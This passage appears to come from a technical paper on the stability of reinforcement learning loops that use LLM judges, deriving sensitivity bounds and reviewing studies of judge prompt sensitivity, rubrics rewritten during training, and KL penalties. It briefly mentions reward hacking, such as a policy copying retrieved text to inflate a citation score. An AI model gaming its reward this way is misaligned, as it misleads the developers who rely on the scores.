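Suppose a frozen judge reads one output at a time. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that the policy with parameters θ writes the output y, and let K(s | y) be the probability that the judge gives y the score s. The judge may be arbitrarily erratic. Its scores may differ sharply between nearly identical outputs, and they may be partly random. A data point is a pair (y, s), which has probability π_θ(y)K(s | y) under θ.

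The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the pairs, this is

½ Σ_y Σ_s |π_θ(y) − π_θ′(y)| K(s | y) = ½ Σ_y |π_θ(y) − π_θ′(y)|,

because the probabilities K(s | y) add up to 1 for each output. The right side is the distance between the two policies. Outputs and scores together therefore shift by exactly as much as the outputs alone, whatever the judge does.

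For example, suppose a policy writes three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an update changes these to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The policy moves by 0.1, and so does the distribution of scored pairs. If the judge scores the outputs 1, 0 and 1, the average score falls from 0.7 to 0.6. If it scores all three 0.5, the average doesn't change, but the distribution of pairs still moves by 0.1.

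In performative reinforcement learning, the condition of Mandal and colleagues limits only how the rewards and transitions respond to the policy, so even this shift doesn't affect it. For a frozen judge and a policy that writes a single answer, ε_r and ε_p are both 0, so any positive penalty λ satisfies the condition in their Theorem 1. Every round of retraining solves the same problem, so full retraining reaches the stable policy in one round.

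A frozen judge can still raise ε if the learner treats scored texts as ordinary training data, for example by fine-tuning on the highest-scoring outputs. Perdomo and colleagues measure shifts by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which depends on both how much probability moves and how far. Suppose the distance between two scored texts is the distance between the texts plus the difference in their scores. Suppose also that two near copies lie 0.01 apart as texts, and the judge scores one 1 and the other 0. If a policy moves 10% of its probability from one copy to the other, the texts shift by 0.001 and the scored texts by 0.101. The erratic judge has made ε about a hundred times larger, though ε is still finite because no probability can move further than the largest distance between two scored texts.

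### The policy's decoding temperature can make the data jump

The decoding temperature T divides a model's logits, its raw scores for each option, before they become probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the option with the highest logit. For example, a policy might write A with probability σ(θ/T) and B otherwise, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The judge always scores A as 1 and B as 0, so it is perfectly consistent.

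The mean score is σ(θ/T), and its slope in θ is σ(θ/T)(1 − σ(θ/T))/T. The slope is steepest at θ = 0, where it equals 1/(4T), or 0.25 at T = 1 and 2.5 at T = 0.1. If an update moves θ from −0.1 to 0.1, the mean score rises from 0.475 to 0.525 at T = 1 and from 0.27 to 0.73 at T = 0.1.

Under greedy decoding, the policy always produces its most probable output, and the mean score jumps from 0 to 1 as θ passes 0, so no finite ε satisfies the sensitivity condition. The judge is the same at all three temperatures, so the jump comes entirely from the policy.

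The same limit holds with more than two outputs. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the probabilities change by at most 1/(2T) per unit of change in the logits, with both changes measured in the same p-norm. It also proves that 1/2 is the smallest constant that works. Many earlier papers used 1, and one wrongly claimed 1/4. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so if the absolute changes in the logits sum to one, the policy moves by at most 1/(4T) in total variation, which matches the example.

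This limit applies to the choice of a single token, the short piece of text a language model writes at each step. If each choice shifts by at most δ in total variation, the distribution of whole outputs with N tokens shifts by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ, which is about 0.39 for δ = 0.001 and N = 500. A policy's distribution of complete answers can therefore shift a lot even when its token probabilities change smoothly.

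Training rarely uses greedy decoding, because the algorithm compares several outputs to the same prompt and greedy decoding would make them identical. The jump can still enter a feedback loop if developers deploy the policy with greedy decoding and revise the judge in response to the policy's outputs.

### When the judge's prompt contains the policy's outputs

A judge with fixed weights and instructions can still respond to the policy when it sees other outputs alongside the one it is scoring. Users often put many items in one prompt to save money, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Judged in Company*. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* describes another case.

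That 2026 paper also shows the judge one example it has already scored, to help it use the scale consistently. If these examples come from the policy being trained, an output's score depends on the policy's other outputs.

Let the judge's prompt contain n outputs besides the one it scores, and suppose the policy wrote them independently. Two constants limit how much the score can respond:

- c is the largest change in score that can result from replacing one of the n outputs.
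- L is the policy's own Lipschitz constant, so the policies θ and θ′ differ by at most L|θ − θ′| in total variation.

Two prompts, one filled by θ and the other by θ′, can be drawn jointly so that matching positions hold the same output as often as possible. If the two output distributions are a total variation distance v apart, the outputs at a given position agree with probability 1 − v. Each position therefore differs with probability at most L|θ − θ′|, and the expected number of differing positions is at most nL|θ − θ′|.

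Now turn the first prompt into the second by replacing the outputs one at a time. A replacement changes nothing where the two outputs agree, and changes the score by at most c where they differ. The expected change in score is therefore at most c·n·L|θ − θ′|, which gives

ε ≤ c·n·L

for the score of any fixed output. This is where prompt sensitivity enters the theorem. Take n = 20 and L = 0.25, the value for the two-output policy at T = 1. With c = 0.3 the bound is 1.5, and with c = 0.05 it is 0.25. If β and γ are both 1, then ρ = ε, and the theorem guarantees convergence for c = 0.05 but not for c = 0.3. At T = 0.1, L is 2.5 and both bounds are ten times larger.

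A judge that adds 0.05 to the score for every A among the 20 outputs reaches the bound. It has c = 0.05, and its mean score has a slope of exactly 0.25 at θ = 0.

For other judges the bound is far too high. Suppose the judge gives a score of 1 if fewer than 10 of the 20 outputs are A, and 0 otherwise. Replacing one output can move the score from 1 to 0, so c = 1 and the bound is 5. The mean score, however, changes by at most 0.90 per unit of θ, because the number of A's varies from prompt to prompt and averaging over prompts smooths the jump.

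This blurring limits how steeply the mean score can change for any judge that scores between 0 and 1. For the two-output policy, the slope of the mean score equals the covariance between the score and the number of A's, divided by T. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, which here are at most ½ and √n/2, so the slope is at most √n/(4T), or 1.12 for n = 20 and T = 1. For c = 0.3, this improves on the bound of 1.5 but still doesn't bring ε below 1. The limit grows with n, and a threshold on many outputs comes close to a true jump. With 10,000 outputs and a threshold at half of them, the steepest slope is about 20.

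The constant c also determines how strong the penalty must be for retraining to converge in performative reinforcement learning. With two possible outputs, the bound becomes ε_r ≤ c·n, without L because Mandal and colleagues measure a policy by its probabilities instead of its parameters. With fixed transitions, retraining converges if λ > ε_r, so λ > 1 is enough for c = 0.05 and λ > 6 is enough for c = 0.3. If A scores 0.2 more than B at the stable point, the penalised policy writes A 60% of the time at λ = 1 and 51.7% of the time at λ = 6.

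With M possible outputs, the same calculation gives ε_r ≤ ½·M·c·n, which is useless for free text because M is so large. The factor M comes from converting total variation into the Euclidean distance that Mandal and colleagues use, so it may reflect the choice of distance more than the judge's behaviour.

All of this assumes that the current policy wrote the n outputs. If the prompt also includes outputs from earlier versions of the policy, the scores depend on the policy's history, and the stricter condition for loops with memory applies.

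### How much rewording changes verdicts

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items with human labels. The judges decided whether a statement was true, rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and chose the better of two passages or two responses. Each item came with two differently worded instructions for the same decision. For example, one used "factually correct" where the other used "accurate".

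Their Judge Sensitivity Score is the share of items on which a judge returns the same verdict under both instructions. It doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdicts both times scores 1. Because a judge may disagree with itself on an identical prompt, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent each prompt twice and subtracted the judge's agreement with itself from the score. On coherence, Llama 3 8B agreed with itself on every item when the prompt was repeated but on only 66.8% when the wording changed, a loss of 0.332.

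The average losses were 0.181 for coherence, 0.057 for factuality, 0.045 for preference between responses and 0.034 for relevance of passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues set 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Once they allowed for similarities between models from the same vendor, only the losses for coherence and factuality clearly exceeded 0.02.

Part of the loss on coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives a rewording more chances to change the verdict. Grouping the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) cut the average loss to 0.074. Most disagreements on the full scale differed by a single point, but one point is still a change of 0.25 in a reward between 0 and 1.

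The subtraction also changes what the number means. If p_k and q_k are the probabilities that a judge returns verdict k under the two wordings, the difference estimates

−½ Σ_k (p_k − q_k)²,

averaged over items. For a judge that always repeats itself, this is minus the share of verdicts that change. For a judge with some randomness, it can be much smaller than the shift in its verdicts. A judge that answers yes with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.7 under the other has shifted by 0.2 in total variation, but the formula gives −0.04. So a small loss doesn't show that a noisy judge is smooth. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself on less than 90% of items.

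Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested more wordings of each prompt in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took established judge prompts, had a language model write four paraphrases of each, and ran all five versions on 12 datasets with five judge models. Human annotators agreed that the versions described the same task.

The study measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The judges' κ was 0.89 over five runs of the same prompt. Across five wordings of the prompt, it fell to 0.24 overall, though it ranged from 0.15 to 0.90 across judge models and criteria. Ten human annotators who worked with the different wordings reached 0.80. Closer paraphrases didn't produce more agreement.

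These changes are easy to miss in an ordinary validation. On the three datasets with public human ratings, switching from the default wording to the best one changed the judge's correlation with people by at most 0.02. But when judges scored four models' answers to factual questions, the models' ranking changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed.

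Training uses only the differences between scores in a group, so if rewording the judge's prompt lowers every score by 0.1, the update doesn't change. If the new wording reverses the ranking of two outputs, training favours the other one.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) made smaller edits to the judge's prompt. They put typos into five important words, added three line breaks, or replaced five verbs and adjectives with synonyms. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a question's difficulty from a student's ability. The paper uses it to separate the judge's use of the scale from the quality of the items.

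Their model gives each item a hidden quality q. The probability that the judge scores the item at least k is

1 / (1 + exp(−w(q − b_k))),

where b_k is the quality at which the judge reaches score k half the time, and w determines how sharply it moves from one score to the next. Each version of the prompt has its own w and b_k, but all versions share the same q for an item. If a typo makes the judge stricter, b_k rises while the items' qualities stay the same.

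For each version, Choi and colleagues calculate the variance in hidden quality among items with the same score. They then divide the standard deviation of this variance across versions by its mean, call the result C_V, and treat values below 0.1 as acceptable. C_V depended heavily on the judge and the criterion. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.03 for the helpfulness of a response but 1.08 for its complexity. On image evaluation, it ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 across the seven judges.

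More detailed instructions with step-by-step reasoning often helped. C_V fell from 0.28 to 0.01 for GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a dialogue sounds, but rose from 0.33 to 0.53 for Llama 4 Scout's ratings of dialogue coherence.

C_V can also miss a change that would matter to a policy. Suppose a typo makes the judge score every item one point lower, and no item was already at the bottom of the scale. The same items still share a score, so the variance within each score is unchanged and the typo adds nothing to C_V.

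### Why these studies do not measure c or ε

All three studies change the judge's instructions and keep the text under evaluation the same. In a loop with fixed instructions, a policy update instead changes the texts that the judge reads, including any other outputs in its prompt. The constant c concerns those other outputs, and ε also depends on how far the policy moves. A judge could be very sensitive to the wording of its instructions and almost indifferent to the other outputs in its prompt, or the reverse.

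The results are directly relevant to ε only if a policy update leads someone to reword the instructions, as when developers rewrite a rubric in response to new outputs. Even then, ε would depend on which policy changes trigger a rewording.

The study by Xie and Alanwar comes closer. They had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 items per task, either one at a time or in random batches of 25, and checked how often a yes-or-no decision changed when an item went into a different batch. For harmful comments and short exam answers, a new batch changed 11–22% of decisions. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. For star ratings of reviews, an easier task for the judges, a new batch changed only 2.9–3.9%.

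A new batch changes which 24 other items accompany a given item, the order of those items, and the item's own position. Xie and Alanwar separated these effects with a model of the hidden scores behind the decisions. Most of the variation between batches came from order and position. When they graded each batch in nine different orders, the choice of accompanying items alone accounted for 11–22% of the variation.

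Yes-or-no decisions magnify small effects. Under the same model, with the cut-off at the median, a change of context that accounts for 1% of the variance in hidden scores reverses 4.5% of decisions, and one that accounts for 10% reverses 14.4%.

These numbers still don't determine c. Suppose redrawing all 24 companions reverses 22% of decisions. If the companions are replaced one at a time, each of those decisions must flip at some replacement. Decisions are scored 0 or 1, so the largest possible change from one replacement, c, is 1. With n = 24 and L = 0.25, the bound c·n·L is 6.

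An average effect per replacement is more useful, but the data show only that it lies between about 0.009 and 0.22. The lower bound is 0.22/24, because 24 replacements together reverse 22% of decisions. The upper bound holds because redrawing one companion at random reverses no more decisions on average than redrawing all of them. A judge that outputs yes whenever an even number of companions are insulting would come close to the upper bound. With the average in place of c, the product c·n·L lies anywhere from 0.055 to 1.32, so the measurements can't show whether the loop meets the condition.

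Whether a companion raises or lowers the score also depends on the judge. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers with and without six other people's responses in the prompt. Adding the responses raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. A value of c measured for one judge may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

| Study | What changes | What the study reports | What it lacks for c and ε |
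|---|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Wording of the instruction | Loss of agreement beyond the judge's own noise | Companions and a changing policy |
| Subasic and colleagues | Wording of the whole judge prompt | Agreement beyond chance, changes in rankings | Companions and a changing policy |
| Choi and colleagues | Typos, line breaks, synonyms | Stability of the judge's scale | Companions and a changing policy |
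| Xie and Alanwar | All 24 companions, their order and the item's position | Share of decisions that change | Effect of one companion, a changing policy |
| Guerra and colleagues | Whether six other responses appear | Change in the rating of the same answer | Effect of one companion, a changing policy |

### An experiment that would measure both

The experiment needs a judge with fixed weights, instructions and decoding settings, and two versions of the policy saved a few updates apart. It also needs a fixed set of outputs to score, for example 200. Each judge prompt contains one of these outputs and 20 companion outputs.

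The total variation distance between the two policies can be estimated because each assigns a computable probability to any text. Let π be the earlier policy and π′ the later one. The estimate is the average of max(0, 1 − π′(y)/π(y)) over outputs y sampled from π. In the earlier example with three outputs, only the first becomes less likely, so the expected value is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4/0.5) = 0.1, which is the correct distance.

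A researcher can measure c by scoring a fixed output in two prompts. In the first, all the companions come from π. The second is identical except that one companion is replaced, in the same position, with an output that π′ wrote for the same task. Across many such pairs, the average size of the change in score shows the typical effect of one companion. The largest few per cent of changes show how big the effect can get, though no sample can establish the true maximum. Sending some prompts twice without a replacement shows how much of the change is the judge's own noise.

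The replacements should also reflect how the policy actually changed. A suitable procedure keeps each companion y with probability min(1, π′(y)/π(y)). Otherwise, it draws outputs y′ from π′, accepting each with probability max(0, 1 − π(y′)/π′(y′)), until one is accepted. This produces the joint draw from the derivation, in which the two prompts differ in as few places as possible. If the policies are 0.05 apart, one companion in 20 differs on average, and 36% of the paired prompts are identical.

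One can measure the response to the policy directly by averaging each output's score over many prompts from π and over the paired prompts from π′, then dividing the size of the difference between the two averages by the distance between the policies. Averaging before taking the size of the difference matters because individual scores may jump up and down without changing the mean. Multiplying the result by L converts it into a change per unit of θ, which is the unit of ε.

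Pairing also reduces the number of prompts the experiment needs. Suppose the goal is to detect a difference of 0.01 in mean score at three standard errors, and scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1. With independent prompts, each output would need 1,800 prompts from each policy. If the difference between paired scores has a standard deviation of 0.03, 81 pairs per output are enough.

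Replacing 1, 2, 5, 10 and all 20 companions would show how the effects combine. If the mean score changes in proportion to the number of replacements, the effects add up and the bound is informative. If it levels off or changes direction, the bound overstates the response.

When a judge prompt shows earlier outputs together with their scores, the experiment should change the text and the score separately. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares a plain prompt with one that adds a randomly chosen earlier score, but the second prompt also contains an attempt number, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the score. Xie and Alanwar changed the texts and verdicts separately. Swapping in the verdicts from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and swapping in its texts changed 9–26%.

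Two further conditions would connect the results to the rest of the theory. The first is a control in which the judge scores each output without companions. According to the derivation for a frozen judge, its scores should not respond to the policy there, so any response beyond the judge's noise would point to a mistake in the setup. The second repeats the measurements under several wordings of the same instructions, which would show whether judges that react strongly to wording also have a large c.

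## Rubrics rewritten during training

A fixed rubric can quickly stop providing a useful training signal. In *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, the reward under fixed rubrics reached the mid-90s on a 100-point scale within about 25 steps and stayed there. Two versions that rewrote the criteria during training averaged 67 and 74. These scores were lower because the criteria were harder, since the method's own outputs scored 91 under the fixed rubrics.

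Rewriting the rubric restores the signal but makes the judge adaptive, so the sensitivity ε depends on what triggers a rewrite and how far the rewrite moves the scores. A rubric that only varies from prompt to prompt doesn't make the judge adaptive. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) generate a new rubric for every turn of a conversation, but they freeze the generator before training the policy.

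### New criteria on every visit to a prompt

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Before training, a language model uses search results to write criteria for each prompt, and these stay in the rubric throughout. During training, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and GPT-4.1 compares them and proposes up to five more criteria. A new criterion may reward a strength that the rubric missed or penalise a fault, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score.

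A second model scores the eight answers on the old and new criteria together, and the policy trains on those scores. Afterwards, the program drops every added criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps the five with the widest spread of scores.

The rewriting happens unconditionally on every visit to a prompt. Training made about 14 passes through the prompts, so each rubric could change about 14 times. The permanent criteria limit how far a score can move. For example, if five permanent and five added criteria carry equal weight, replacing all the added ones changes a score by at most 0.5.

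Without the added criteria, average benchmark performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. Shao and colleagues report that a small KL penalty (τ = 0.001) helped stability. Answer length and the number of searches fell at first, rose slowly, then declined again. They suggest that the policy first unlearned habits from earlier supervised training and later adapted to limits on length and searches, so they don't attribute these phases to the changing rubrics.

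### A rubric generator that learns alongside the policy

At each training step in Ding and colleagues' system, the policy writes four answers to a medical question and the generator writes four rubrics of about ten criteria each. A fixed judge scores all 16 pairs of answer and rubric. An answer's reward is its average score over the four rubrics, which reduces the noise from any single rubric.

The generator's own reward has four equally weighted parts:

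- how widely its rubric spreads the four answers' scores
- how different its criteria are from one another
- how closely the rubric resembles one that experts wrote for the question
- how much an answer improves when the policy revises it with the rubric in view

The policy and the rubric generator both update at every step, without a separate trigger. There is no cap on how far a score can move, but the generator's learning rate is a quarter of the policy's, and a KL penalty keeps the generator close to its starting point. Because the generator's parameters change in small steps, the average score over its possible rubrics also changes gradually.

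On hard medical cases, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 36.6% of the available points, compared with 27.8% for a policy trained on the experts' fixed rubrics. Rubrics from a frozen generator also beat the experts' rubrics, but by a smaller margin, so part of the gain doesn't come from adaptation. Ding and colleagues describe the rewards as stable, but they ran each experiment only once, so they couldn't measure how much training varies between runs.

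### Replacing criteria that every output satisfies

*RARE* (Tian, Xu et al., 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter policy to write video scripts from short requests. Each request has a rubric of three to eight criteria, and the policy writes eight scripts for it. GPT-5.4 replaces up to three criteria on which all eight scripts get full marks. The new criteria target differences between the scripts, and the judge rescores the same scripts before the policy updates. Each new criterion has the same maximum score as the one it replaces, so the reward always ranges from 0 to 1. The other criteria and their scores stay the same.

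A revision can therefore change a script's score by at most the replaced criteria's share of the total points. With six equally weighted criteria, that share is 1/6 for one replacement and 1/2 for three. Typical changes were much smaller. In the best version, whose new criteria target flaws, the eight scripts got full marks on the old criteria and averaged 82% on the new ones. That lowers the average total score by 0.03 for one replacement and by 0.09 for three.

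The policy saw each request twice, and 31% of these visits (3,336 of about 10,700) led to a revision. In 78% of revisions, the new criteria gave the eight scripts different scores. Averaged over four training runs, the best version scored 75.8 out of 100 on a fixed evaluation, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics. Shao and colleagues' method, adapted to the same task, scored 70.4, so adding criteria during training doesn't always beat a fixed rubric.

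Tian and colleagues also tried one shared rubric for each type of video, which they revised five times at even intervals. They accepted a revision only if the average score of 12 to 16 sample scripts changed by no more than 0.35. Revising the shared rubrics gained 1.1 points over keeping them fixed. To isolate the effect of a single revision, they continued training from the same checkpoint with either the old or the revised rubric. The revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20.

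### Training the policy and the generator in turns

Chen and colleagues' system, RACE, uses a single 8-billion-parameter model as both policy and rubric generator, with thresholds to decide which role to train. A smaller frozen model does the scoring. Each policy update uses 64 prompts with eight outputs each. A prompt counts as saturated if its eight scores are high and have a standard deviation of at most 0.06. When a running average of the share of saturated prompts reaches 0.40, policy training pauses and the generator trains on stored pairs of outputs that earlier rubrics had barely separated. Policy training resumes when the generator's average reward over five steps is no more than 0.005 above its average over the previous five.

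These two thresholds are only starting values. The program adjusts them to aim for about 25 policy steps and 12 generator steps per phase.

Crossing the 0.40 threshold starts a series of small updates to the generator rather than swapping one rubric for another, so scores change gradually even though the training procedure switches abruptly. The total change has no cap. Because the generator and the policy share weights, training the generator also changes the policy, which the usual division into a learner and its data doesn't allow for.

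RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for an earlier system with fixed phases of 50 steps and 71.4 for a version of RACE with random phase lengths. After 500 policy updates, RACE gave all eight outputs the same score on 22% of prompts, and the earlier system did so on 44%. This is some evidence that RACE's scores continue to distinguish between outputs for longer, although the two percentages come from different sets of prompts.

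### A threshold at 80%

Under a simpler rule, developers rewrite the rubric whenever more than 80% of the outputs in a batch pass it. The true pass rate p is the probability that an output from the current policy passes.

If developers knew p exactly, the scores would jump at p = 0.8. No finite ε would then satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and retraining could alternate forever, as in the earlier example with a jump at ½. Some weaker guarantees still hold when there are such jumps.

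In practice, developers see only a batch of n outputs, whose pass rate varies by chance. With n = 10, the rule triggers a rewrite when nine or ten outputs pass, which has probability

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.

This is 0.15 at p = 0.7, 0.38 at p = 0.8 and 0.74 at p = 0.9, so the jump has become a smooth curve.

To find the slope of the curve, raise every output's chance of passing by 0.001. Each output then has a probability of 0.001 of switching from fail to pass. Such a switch triggers a rewrite only if it carries the batch over the threshold, which requires exactly 0.8n passes among the other n − 1 outputs. Therefore

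slope = n × P(exactly 0.8n of the other n − 1 outputs pass).

For n = 10 and p = 0.8, the probability that exactly eight of nine outputs pass is 9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 = 0.302, so the slope is 3.02. For larger batches, the bell-curve approximation gives

slope ≈ √n / √(2π × 0.8 × 0.2),

and the denominator is 1.003, so the slope is almost exactly √n.

| Batch size n | Exact slope at p = 0.8 | Bell-curve approximation | Change in an output's mean score per unit of p, if a rewrite costs it 0.5 |
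|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.02 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.93 | 9.97 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 15.8 |

In small batches, the curve is steepest slightly above the threshold. With n = 10, the slope peaks at 3.9, near p = 0.89.

An abrupt rule applied to a random batch therefore produces a steep but finite response, which becomes steeper as the estimate of the pass rate becomes more accurate. For the two-output policy from the previous section at temperature 1, the pass rate changes by 0.16 per unit of θ when p = 0.8. If a rewrite lowers an output's score by 0.5, the output's mean score changes by about 0.8 per unit of θ for n = 100 and 2.5 for n = 1,000. With β and γ equal to 1, the theorem's condition holds for n = 100 but not for n = 1,000.

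This smoothing applies to a single batch, but a rewritten rubric usually stays in force, and the chance that a rewrite has happened grows with each training step. With batches of 10, a policy whose pass rate stays at 0.7 has a 15% chance of triggering a rewrite at each step and a 96% chance within 20 steps. With batches of 100, the chance within 20 steps is about 16%. This dependence on training time breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution map.

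Tian and colleagues' rule applies when all eight outputs satisfy a criterion, which happens with probability p⁸ if each output satisfies it independently with probability p. The slope of this curve is 8p⁷, which is at most 8. Multiplying by the average drop of 0.03 for one criterion in six gives a response of at most 0.24 per unit of p. With the largest possible drop, 1/6, the limit is about 1.3. Smaller groups would flatten the curve but cause more mistakes. Tian and colleagues measured how often a subset of the eight scripts had full marks but another script didn't. This false-saturation rate was 13.2% when they looked at four scripts and 4.7% when they looked at six.

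### Ways to soften a rewrite

The evidence that abrupt changes harm training is indirect. In *RISE-RL* (2026), a policy trained with the rubric's criteria in its own prompt lost much of its reward when most of them disappeared from the prompt after about 100 steps, and it never fully recovered. However, that change affected the policy's input and not the scoring. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a judge that failed 3% of criteria when the reward peaked and 19% at the end of training, and attributes the rise to inconsistent verdicts on outputs of similar quality. Rescoring the earlier outputs at the end of training would show whether the judge's verdicts had changed.

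Developers could score outputs with a weighted average of the old and new rubrics. Suppose the new rubric's weight rises linearly from 0 at a batch pass rate of 0.7 to 1 at 0.9. One more pass raises the batch pass rate by 1/n and the weight by at most 5/n. Summed over the n outputs, these changes give a slope of at most 5 for any batch size, compared with 31.5 for the abrupt rule at n = 1,000.

This works only if the weight depends on the pass rate. If developers instead phase in the new rubric over 50 steps once the pass rate crosses a threshold, two nearly identical policies on either side of the threshold still end up with different rubrics.

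None of the four systems blends rubrics in this way. Shao and colleagues and Tian and colleagues keep some criteria while changing others, and *AMARIS* (2026) has anchor criteria that never change. Keeping some criteria makes each change to the rubric smaller, but the change is still abrupt.

**Random switching.** Developers could also rewrite the rubric with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 over the same range. The average score is the same as with blending, but individual scores are noisier. The closest existing method is *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step to discourage reward hacking. Its random choice doesn't depend on the policy, so it makes the scores noisier but no more sensitive to the policy, and it would not soften a threshold rule.

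Limiting each score's change to 0.1 per revision reduces the response at n = 100 from 5.0 to about 1.0 per unit of p. Tian and colleagues set two looser limits. They allow at most three criteria to be replaced per revision, but this rarely mattered because more than three were eligible in only 6% of revisions. They also limit the change in the average score to 0.35, which lets individual scores move further. *AMARIS* caps the total reward at 5 points. It also instructs the model that revises the rubric to make minor changes or none while training is going well, because drastic changes can destabilise the policy.

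A cap on scores may not limit the policy update, however. All four systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization, which subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight outputs all score 0.9, they have no effect on the update. If a new criterion then lowers one score by 0.01, that output's normalised score becomes −2.65 and the others' become 0.38. A drop of 0.5 would give the same values. Chen and colleagues skip prompts whose scores have a standard deviation below a threshold, initially 0.03. This avoids updates based on tiny differences, but the update now jumps when the standard deviation crosses the threshold.

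*MetaRubric* (2026) revises its rubric only between stages of policy updates, shifting weight towards the groups of criteria that the policy fails most and clarifying ambiguous wording. The judge is fixed within each stage, but the policy moves further before the judge changes, which can make the loop less stable.

The one-line example from earlier shows this. Let the judge's preferred amount of headings be z = 0.2 − 1.2θ, and let the policy take k gradient steps of size 0.1 between revisions. Each step leaves 90% of the distance to the current z, so a full cycle multiplies the distance to the stable point by

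2.2 × 0.9ᵏ − 1.2.

With k = 1, the factor is 0.78. With k = 6, it is −0.03, and the loop settles almost immediately. With k = 23, it is −1.005, and the loop diverges. If the judge instead prefers more headings as the policy uses more, as in z = 0.2 + 1.2θ, the loop diverges for every k.

When Chen and colleagues aimed for phases of 10 and 5 steps instead of 25 and 12, the benchmark average fell from 73.0 to 71.4. Revising more often made the policy worse in that experiment, but the result doesn't show whether the loop became more or less stable.

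These comparisons all measure the quality of the trained policy, not how much the scores change when the policy changes. The experiment proposed earlier for companion outputs could be adapted to measure that change. One would run the full revision procedure many times from each of the two saved versions of the policy, with the same starting rubric and fresh batches, and compare the average scores that the resulting rubrics give the fixed outputs. Repeating this with batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 outputs would show whether a threshold rule becomes steeper in proportion to √n.

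## How far a policy moves when its reward model is retrained

In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers repeatedly collect preferences on the policy's latest outputs, retrain the reward model on those preferences, and optimise the policy against the new scores. Wolf and colleagues conclude that Theorem 3.5 does not guarantee convergence for this loop, because the best policy responds so sharply to small changes in the reward model that the distribution map generally has no finite sensitivity ε. They add that developers could adjust the loop to come closer to the theorem's conditions.

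The argument for this conclusion takes up one paragraph of an appendix and concerns the best policy. Wolf and colleagues did not measure how far any policy moved when its reward model changed. For a policy that fully optimises its objective, that distance can be calculated and depends on the KL penalty τ.

### What the KL penalty guarantees

For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the expected score minus the KL penalty is

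π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where r(y) is the score of answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) includes a short proof that this optimum is unique.

Suppose retraining changes every answer's score by at most δ. Each factor exp(r(y)/τ) then grows or shrinks by at most a factor of exp(δ/τ). Take any set of answers, for example all answers with headings, and consider the odds that the policy writes one of them. Z cancels out of the odds, so they change by at most a factor of exp(2δ/τ), and their logarithm changes by at most 2δ/τ. A probability changes by at most 1/4 per unit of log-odds. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is therefore at most

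δ/(2τ).

This bound holds for any number of possible answers. The exact worst case is tanh(δ/(2τ)), which is slightly smaller. This shift occurs when the log-odds of some set of answers move from −δ/τ to δ/τ. At δ = τ, the probability of that set rises from 0.27 to 0.73, a shift of 0.46, while the bound gives 0.5.

Wolf and colleagues set the penalty τ to 0.0001. At that value, a change of 0.0001 in the scores can move almost half of the policy's probability. At τ = 0.1, the same change moves at most 0.05%. The policy's response is Lipschitz in both cases, but the constant is a thousand times larger at τ = 0.0001.

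| KL penalty τ | Largest shift if scores change by 0.0001 | Largest shift if scores change by 0.01 | Probability of an answer that leads by 0.1, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 46% | 99.995% |
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 5% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 52% |

As with the quadratic penalty λ, a stable response has a drawback. The policy also becomes less sensitive to small differences in quality, as the last column shows.

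The value of τ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the scores, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of preference. In the first iteration of the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, quality collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from the reference, the average of log(π/π_ref), passed about 200. At their τ of 0.0001, the penalty for a divergence of 200 is only 0.02 points. A lead of that size means a 50.5% chance of preference, so the penalty can hardly have constrained the policy.

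To apply the theorem, one has to convert this bound into a sensitivity. Let B be the most that any score can change per unit of change in the reward model's parameters φ, and let Δ be the largest distance between two data points. Each data point contains two independent answers from the policy, so the data shift by at most twice as much as the policy does, or δ/τ. The labeller's standard is fixed, so the labels add nothing to the shift in total variation. This gives

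ε ≤ BΔ/τ.

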